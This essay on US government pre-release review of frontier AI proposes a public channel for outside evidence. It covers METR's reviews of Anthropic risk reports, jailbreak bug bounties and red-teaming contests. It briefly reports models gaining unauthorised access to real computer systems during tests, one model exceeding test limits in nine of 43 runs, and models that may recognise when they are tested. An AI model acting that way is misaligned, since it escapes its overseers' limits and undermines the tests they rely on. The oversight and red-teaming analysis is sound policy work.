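The government's first release, in mid-September, had 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus learned little from it beyond the names of two officials involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and documents identifying the trusted partners who get early access to models.

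On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. They are the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

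The dates on that list show that officials were already clearing partners for early access on 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, although Constantin had described it as unclassified. That description may have been wrong, or officials may have classified some or all of the document later.

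### Which parts need to be secret

The government argues that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". There are good reasons to keep some of the material secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, which would make the results meaningless. A developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. Attackers could use tests built around unpatched software flaws, or a list of companies that already have access to a powerful unreleased model.

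But these reasons don't apply to everything in a review framework. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes, which harms count and how a developer can dispute the result. It could also describe the threshold in words. For example, it might announce that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, but keep the test networks and passing scores secret. Exam boards similarly publish a syllabus but not the questions.

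A foreign government might learn something from such a description, but Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes much more about what particular models can do, including Mythos's performance on a 32-step network attack.

The government says it can't separate any releasable part from the rest. Outsiders can't easily assess that claim, but seven pages could hardly contain a full set of test questions, so probably much of the framework describes procedure. A judge can read it in private and decide whether some passages could safely be released. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy makes corruption more likely, as well as mistakes that greater openness could prevent.

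Publishing the criteria would at least make rule-level input possible, such as an objection that the threshold ignores attacks on hospital equipment.

### What outsiders can examine instead

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model and its test results. California's law also requires them to publish safety frameworks, and some release risk reports in which they argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

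The developer writes all these documents and chooses what to include, but careful readers can still find important information in them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of the August report focused on Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The article instead highlighted the report's disclosure that, for about 11 months, filters meant to stop models from helping someone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors.

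Another commentator, Mowshowitz, discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report* an incident in which AI agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. In both cases, Anthropic had already published the facts. An agency might still benefit from having someone point them out, particularly if its staff had not had time to read all 186 pages. But neither commentator had access to evidence the company had left out.

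### METR's review of the risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did see some of the missing evidence. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes), which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither. METR made small edits after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

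METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But it thought this was mainly because the abilities of July's models were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. If so, the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model with the same safeguards.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if one existed. It could therefore agree with Anthropic's conclusion while doubting that the methods behind it were reliable.

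After reading examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reviewer who had read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mostly because the models' abilities were limited.

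This is good evidence that access can change an expert's judgement, though it is hard to check whether the new judgement is correct. A catastrophe would show that the risk had been real, but the risk could have been high even if none occurred. The review also appeared 97 days after the assessment's date, more than three times the length of the government's review window.

### What other expert reviews added

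Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could see what the public version would leave out. For a later review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak.

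Outside criticism seems to have improved Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. These events don't show that Anthropic changed a model or delayed a release.

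Preparing for an outside review can also uncover mistakes. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. The company noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have taken longer to find the fourth incident without METR's involvement.

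Government testers with special access have also found things that the public could not have found. In the British tests where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, it ran without its usual cyber safeguards and exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given it internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. An outsider using the model with its normal safeguards could easily have missed the problem.

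In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under the new arrangement, the company gave up its right to veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to any redactions.

The public may still see little of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR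 again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The limits of selected experts

METR's reviews show what experts can contribute when a company gives them confidential information. Anthropic chose METR and set the terms, so the reviews aren't examples of structured public input. Contributors to an open channel would usually have much less information.

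Anthropic's choice of reviewer has also drawn criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR has criticised Anthropic, which suggests it can still disagree with the company, but readers can't tell whether these ties softened its conclusions.

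Reviewers chosen by a government might be more independent, but the public would still have to trust their judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science of AI risk is too immature for that trust. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If the evidence were public, other experts could challenge the reviewers' reasoning as well as the company's.

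Relying on withheld evidence involves a trade-off that patent offices rarely face, because a patent examiner and a volunteer can read the same document and argue about what it means. When METR and Anthropic disagree about withheld evidence, outsiders can read both conclusions but can't judge who is right.

### Bug bounties and public testing events

Developers have also invited larger groups to look for flaws, sometimes paying them. The results are better evidence about open participation than METR's reviews are, though most concern older models and safeguards.

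In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic described two tests of a system designed to block dangerous requests. In a bug bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the safeguards for a whole set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

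The open test therefore found a weakness that the earlier one had not. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had changed the system between the tests to refuse fewer harmless questions. But the open test supports the idea that one contributor among hundreds can make a channel worthwhile. Anthropic could also confirm the result by checking the answers, without relying on the participant's credentials.

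*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger contest, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents from several developers to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. If officials spent half an hour checking each attempt by hand, they would need 900,000 hours. Organisers can make the work manageable by defining a violation in advance, so that software can do most of the checking. The 60,000 successes overstate how much the contest revealed, since many participants may have used the same basic method.

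Live events have attracted large numbers too. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations (Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, 2024). Turnout is less of a problem when organisers provide the models, a venue and a specific task than when they offer little more than a website, as Britain's Peer-to-Patent pilot did.

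The following year's event was more like patent review. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants could win cash by showing that the institute needed to correct or add to its public documentation of the model. A panel that included the model's safety staff judged their reports.

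OLMo's documentation partly served the purpose of a patent claim. Participants could read what the developer had said about the model, and the panel could use the same statements to decide whether a report was relevant. Participants also had the model itself. An agency could copy this approach for released models, but not for a model whose documentation and behaviour are both still secret.

These events show that members of the public can find real flaws, but not how many of those flaws a government tester would have missed or whether the findings would have changed a release decision. In the US patent office's first pilot, most examiners finished their own search before reading the volunteers' submissions, but nobody seems to have done the same when reviewing AI models.

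### Reporting flaws without spreading them

A person who finds a serious flaw outside an organised event has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it warns users but creates an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Telling only the developer is safer, but other companies' models may have the same flaw, and those companies won't know to fix it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind the reporting of software security flaws. It proposes standard report forms and clear rules for researchers. It also calls for developers to set up disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect people who test models in good faith. Without that protection, a researcher who breaks a company's terms of use during a test could lose access to the model or face legal action.

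Their third proposal is a way to pass reports to everyone affected, since a single flaw may concern several developers as well as companies that build products on their models. An agency that received such reports could warn all of them at once. It would also have to keep the details secure until they had fixed the problem, which could take longer than 30 days.

Confidential reporting makes it harder to tell whether outside input is useful. The patent office can place a volunteer's document in a public file, where researchers can later see whether an examiner relied on it. If an AI agency kept a report secret and the developer quietly fixed the flaw, the contributor might never learn whether the report made a difference. The agency could publish a short description of the type of flaw and what changed, but leave out the steps to reproduce the flaw.

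## Designing a public submission channel for AI review

An outsider's report has already helped take a frontier model off the market. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes how another company found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The company told administration officials who had not been involved in testing the model, and export controls followed. A Wall Street Journal story that Sexton cites traces the controls to talks between US officials and the chief executive of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own AI models.

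A graduate student who found the same jailbreak would probably not have got a meeting. Sexton also points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. Officials running a public channel would have to check the student's report the same way as Amazon's, and try the same attack on comparable models before acting against one of them.

The government is already building a system that could take such reports. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will set up a way for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Adding a public form to the planned company system might be easier than building a new system at CAISI.

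### Who may submit and what they send

Anyone outside the reviewing agency should be able to submit, because officials can't predict who will know something useful. In Anthropic's public challenge, only one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. The UK Intellectual Property Office barred its examiners from registering as reviewers in its pilot. An AI agency should also bar its testers from submitting, or it won't know how much outsiders have added.

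Contributors should be able to stay anonymous when the agency can reproduce what they report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three allowed anonymity. For claims it can't test, the agency could require a name and keep it confidential.

The people who receive reports want detail, but the people who write them want a short form. Existing forms vary widely in how many fields they require. One of OpenAI's forms has four required fields, while the form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields, which can grow to 30 depending on the answers. They have not yet measured whether it brings in more or better reports.

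Developers said they need to know the model's version, how the person reached it (through a website, for example, or inside another company's product) and where the person was. Most forms ask only for the model's name. An agency would also need the steps to reproduce the problem, the number of attempts and failures, and the test or safety claim that the result contradicts. It should ask whether the contributor has published the flaw or plans to, since a public flaw is more urgent. Only two of the 12 systems ask about publication.

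Patent examiners had no time to search 200-page manuals for the point of a submission, so an AI agency should require contributors to identify the relevant passage. The patent office also rejected evidence because the accompanying description contained legal argument. An AI agency should ignore any opinion in the description and keep the evidence.

### Recruiting experts and showing them the gaps

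Judging by Britain's patent pilot, a website and a press release will not attract enough participants. In the first American pilot, review groups tended to have about one extra reference for every four extra people. If AI experts responded at the same rate, an agency would have to recruit about 160 people to get 40 submissions. At half an hour per person, that would take 80 hours.

The UK Intellectual Property Office was afraid of seeming to target particular applicants. It later suggested building communities around subjects and letting their members choose which applications to examine. An AI agency could similarly keep lists of people who know about hospital networks, industrial controls or virology, and write to the relevant list whenever it opened a question in that field. It could use the same lists for every developer's models, so no company could complain that officials had recruited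 critics of its product.

Experts also need to know what the agency has already found. In Britain, the published search results seem to have discouraged some people from contributing, but they may have prevented duplicate submissions. The UK office proposed that the website's main list show how many damaging documents the examiner had found for each application. Reviewers could then use the low numbers to identify applications that needed help, and officials wouldn't have to choose which ones to highlight.

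An AI agency could publish a list of the areas it has tested and how thoroughly it tested each one. The list might show 40 tests of attacks on office networks and none of attacks on hospital equipment. This would reveal less than publishing the results, but a developer could still use the list to decide which areas to neglect. Officials should write down their own findings before they read any submissions, as most examiners did in the first American pilot.

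### Sorting submissions and declaring interests

Peer-to-Patent's organisers set up voting and a cap of ten references to handle a flood of submissions, but the flood never came. An AI review channel might well be flooded, because chatbots make it easy to write false reports. Voting wouldn't help, since anyone submitting fake reports could also create fake voters. A cap on total submissions would be worse, because whoever flooded the channel first could use up the limit, blocking genuine reports.

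The channel would work better if it limited each submission to one claim and a few pages, and limited how many each contributor could send in a round. Software could then run every reported prompt on the model and rank those that produce the reported result first. Among reports that software can't test, officials could read those from people whose earlier reports had proved accurate, plus a random sample of the rest, because first-time contributors have no record.

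Contributors should declare who employs them, who paid for the work and whether they have a financial stake in any AI developer. Asking only whether they compete with the company would have missed Amazon's mixed incentives, since it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hold it back. Declarations are easy to falsify, so officials should use them to decide what else to check rather than whether to read a report.

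### Replies and timing

The agency should answer every contributor, even though no court is likely to enforce a duty to respond in a voluntary scheme. It could give one of four answers: the problem was reproducible and new to the agency, already known, not reproducible, or irrelevant. Publishing running totals for each answer would also give the public a measure of the quality of submissions.

Frontier release schedules leave little time for public comment. The median gap between one leading company's frontier releases in 2026 was 49 days, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). If the public had 60 days to comment on each released model, that company would typically launch another before the period ended. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider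 whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

A permanent channel would fit this pace better than one that opened for each model. Outsiders would submit failures they had found in released models, and the agency would keep the ones it could reproduce. When a new model arrived for testing, officials could run the whole collection on it within days. Contributors would not need access to the new model or even need to know it existed.

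This method would miss dangers that first appear in the new model. It would also become less useful if developers trained their models to pass the stored tests without fixing the underlying weakness. The agency could vary the wording of each test and withhold some tests from developers. It could accept comments on the test methods at any time of year.

### Levels of access

Some questions about a model need answers before its release, and answering them takes access that an agency can't give to everyone. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its answers. The middle level adds limited information about its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, evaluators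 can examine all of its internals and retrain it. Evaluators also get more documents from the developer at each higher level.

Deeper access helps evaluators find abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, but it also creates more opportunities to steal a developer's secrets. An evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think that temporary accounts, activity logs and controlled interfaces can probably manage these risks. Those measures are practical for a dozen known evaluators but not for several hundred strangers.

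A public channel could therefore offer different access to different people:

| Contributor | Access before release | What they could send |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Published documents and earlier models | Reproducible failures, and tests for the agency to run |
| Vetted volunteer | Prompts and answers only | Failures in the new model |
| Contracted assessor | Some or all of the model's internals | A full evaluation |

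People could earn vetted access by submitting reports on released models, provided the agency could reproduce their findings. This would favour proven skill over connections, and an unknown student could qualify within a few months. Contributors without access could still write tests for officials to run. The agency might return only a pass or fail, which would reveal little about the model, though running the tests would take staff time.

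Time limits also weaken evaluations by experts who have access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, an evaluation group, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Volunteers with jobs would need longer, so an agency that wanted their help would have to give them access near the start of its 30 days.

### The proposals now on the table

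The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of frontier models, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to models. A hospital chain that officials had left out could then show that it met the criteria. But neither recommendation would give the public a way to submit evidence.

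The main objection is that these centres are independent of the developers but not of the government. The Federation of American Scientists counts their working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, and many of their contracts come from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was wrong. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre for the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff, which would at least put the assessors under a different department from the NSA.

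Ball and Frazier would rely on voluntary tests and existing agency powers. Developers would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before release. If the tests showed a serious threat, CAISI would tell CISA. CISA could then draw on an emergency fund to help local governments and companies protect their networks, provided its director first found that a significant incident was likely to occur "imminently". The public would benefit mostly by receiving this help. But Ball and Frazier also want CAISI to base its conclusions on publicly disclosed evaluations, which would let outsiders criticise CAISI's methods.

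Sexton objects that a developer can walk away from any voluntary scheme. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the administration's framework is voluntary in name only. Both could be right about different companies, since a developer with large government contracts may feel unable to refuse a request to take part, while one without them can ignore it.

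Sexton wants Congress to require AI models to pass a review before release. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors would conduct the reviews, and CAISI would get at least $100 million a year. The public's role would be to read evaluations that were "as transparent as practicable". Sexton acknowledges the main objection, that a president could block models for reasons unrelated to safety. Private auditors might reduce that risk, but the developers would pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors.

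Safety reviews in other fields give outsiders a larger role. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* notes that drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that others can examine later. A submission channel could be added to any of the three AI proposals, though a classified assessment would be the hardest to add one to. The channel would matter most under Sexton's proposal, because a company whose model the government had blocked would want to know whether the evidence came from a rival.

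### When a channel would pay for itself

Whether a channel is worth running depends on how many submissions tell officials something new. Suppose an agency receives n submissions and spends c hours on each, plus a fixed F hours on recruiting and administration. Suppose also that each new finding is worth v hours, meaning that the agency would willingly spend that much staff time to get it. If a share s of the submissions contain a new finding, the benefit is s × n × v hours and the cost is n × c + F. The channel pays for itself if:

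s > (c + F/n) / v

As an illustration, take 40 submissions at three hours each, a fixed cost of 80 hours and a value of 100 hours per finding. The threshold is (3 + 80/40)/100, or 5 per cent, so the agency would break even with two new findings. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value of a finding:

| Value of a new finding | Share needed | New findings needed in 40 submissions |
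|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 25% | 10 |
| 50 hours | 10% | 4 |
| 100 hours | 5% | 2 |
| 200 hours | 2.5% | 1 |
| 500 hours | 1% | 0.4 |

If a finding is worth 100 hours, the first American Peer-to-Patent pilot would fail, because less than 3 per cent of its references were both new to the examiner and used in a rejection. At that rate, a finding would have to be worth about 190 hours for the pilot to pass. The Australian pilot, with a rate of 7.5 per cent, would pass if a finding were worth more than 67 hours. Both rates are minimums, and a failure in an AI model may be much easier or harder to find than an old document.

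One way to estimate v is by how long staff would take to find the same thing. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 3,700 hours, and four of them passed every level, or about 925 hours per success. If a finding were worth that much staff time, the agency would need only one in every 185 submissions to contain one. But government testers with better access might find the same flaw faster, and a flaw that has no bearing on the agency's decision is worth nothing to it, however long it took to find.

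Many worthless submissions could easily reverse the result. Suppose 360 worthless reports arrive along with the original 40, two of which contain new findings. Reading all 400 would take 1,280 hours, for a benefit of 200 hours. If software cut the time for each worthless report to six minutes, the total would fall to 236 hours, and the channel would break even if each finding was worth 118 hours. Good sorting therefore matters more than a modest improvement in the quality of genuine submissions.

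The formula also leaves out the burden on contributors and developers. The US patent office estimates that a preissuance submission takes ten hours to prepare. If AI submissions took as long, contributors would spend 400 hours on the original 40 submissions, and counting that time would raise the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent. A false alarm that delayed a launch would also harm the developer.

For the agency, money is a smaller problem than time. CAISI has about $15 million this year, its usual $10 million plus half of a $10 million loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Spending 200 hours on each of 15 models would cost $300,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, or 2 per cent of the budget. But 200 hours is five working weeks for one person, so the agency would need at least two people on each model to finish within 30 days.

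### Testing the idea on whole models

The obvious trial would randomly assign models to a review with or without public input. Officials would then compare how often each kind of review produced a new material finding, meaning one serious enough to affect the agency's conclusion. If that happened in 10 per cent of ordinary reviews and 25 per cent of those with public input, the trial would need about 100 models in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If public input raised the rate only to 15 per cent, the trial would need nearly 700 in each.

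Far too few frontier models are released for a trial of 200. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted a model as near the frontier if its training used at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 such models a year until 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 6 to 35. At 15 a year, the trial would take 13 years. Even if all five companies with CAISI agreements released a model every 49 days, it would take more than five years, and by then the early results would describe obsolete models.

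An agency could get some evidence sooner by using each review as its own control. Officials would finish testing and record their findings before opening the submissions. Independent judges would then decide which findings were new and material, without knowing whether each came from staff or the public. The agency would not need a second group of models for comparison, but a year's results would still be imprecise. If public input added something important in two of 15 reviews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent.

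CAISI could start with the 40 or more assessments it had completed by May 2026. Outsiders could test the models that are now publicly available, and officials could compare the results with their original records. The comparison could show what CAISI had missed, but not whether the public could have found it in time, because the outsiders would have had months to use the models and read about their flaws.

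### Testing the idea on questions

Randomly assigning individual test questions to public input would provide many more cases. A review might contain 20 questions, such as whether a model can move from a guest account to full control of a network, or whether it can recognise that it is being tested. The agency would choose ten at random, publish them and invite submissions. Its staff would answer the other ten without public input. Reviewing ten models would yield 200 questions and take about eight months at the forecast pace.

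Choosing questions at random within each model also makes the comparison fairer. An unusually dangerous model would contribute equally to both groups, so it couldn't make public input look better or worse than it was. If the agency assigned whole models instead, 20 questions about the same model might provide little more information than one, because their answers would probably have a lot in common.

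However, splitting a review into questions does not help if the trial still counts only rare, serious findings. If the findings behind the 10 and 25 per cent rates for whole reviews were spread evenly over 20 questions, the rates for a single question would be about 0.5 and 1.4 per cent. The trial would then need roughly 3,700 questions from 186 models, which is hardly fewer models than before.

The trial would need fewer questions if it measured a more common outcome. For example, it could count how often the agency changed its recorded answer to a question or discovered that the test was faulty. If that happened for 10 per cent of the questions that staff answered alone and 25 per cent of those with public input, 200 questions would be enough. The judges would have to check that the changes were corrections, since the agency could also change a right answer to a wrong one.

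The same trial could settle two arguments that the patent pilots left open. The agency could recruit experts for a random half of the published questions and, in a separate random draw, choose which questions to publish with its own findings. Each comparison would have only about 50 questions in each group, so it would detect only large effects.

The agency could not reuse a question after publishing it, so it would need to write spare questions of similar difficulty before the trial and choose at random which to publish. It would also have to keep the staff who read submissions away from the unpublished questions. Otherwise, a contributor's trick for getting past one safeguard could improve the staff's answers to both published and unpublished questions, and the trial would understate the value of public input.

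A question-level trial would not measure whether public input changed any release decision, because an agency might correct 15 answers and still reach the same conclusion about every model. The trial would also miss dangers that arise when a model combines several minor abilities that each look harmless when tested alone.

A trial of the channel would be weakest on problems that no official had thought to ask about, which may be where outsiders have most to offer. The agency could add an open question to every review, inviting evidence of any danger the tests didn't cover. With only one such question per model, there would be too few answers for statistical analysis, so officials would have to judge them case by case. An eight-month trial could also miss lobbying and falling turnout, which might take years to appear, because it could end while contributors were still enthusiastic and before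 companies had learned how to exploit the channel.
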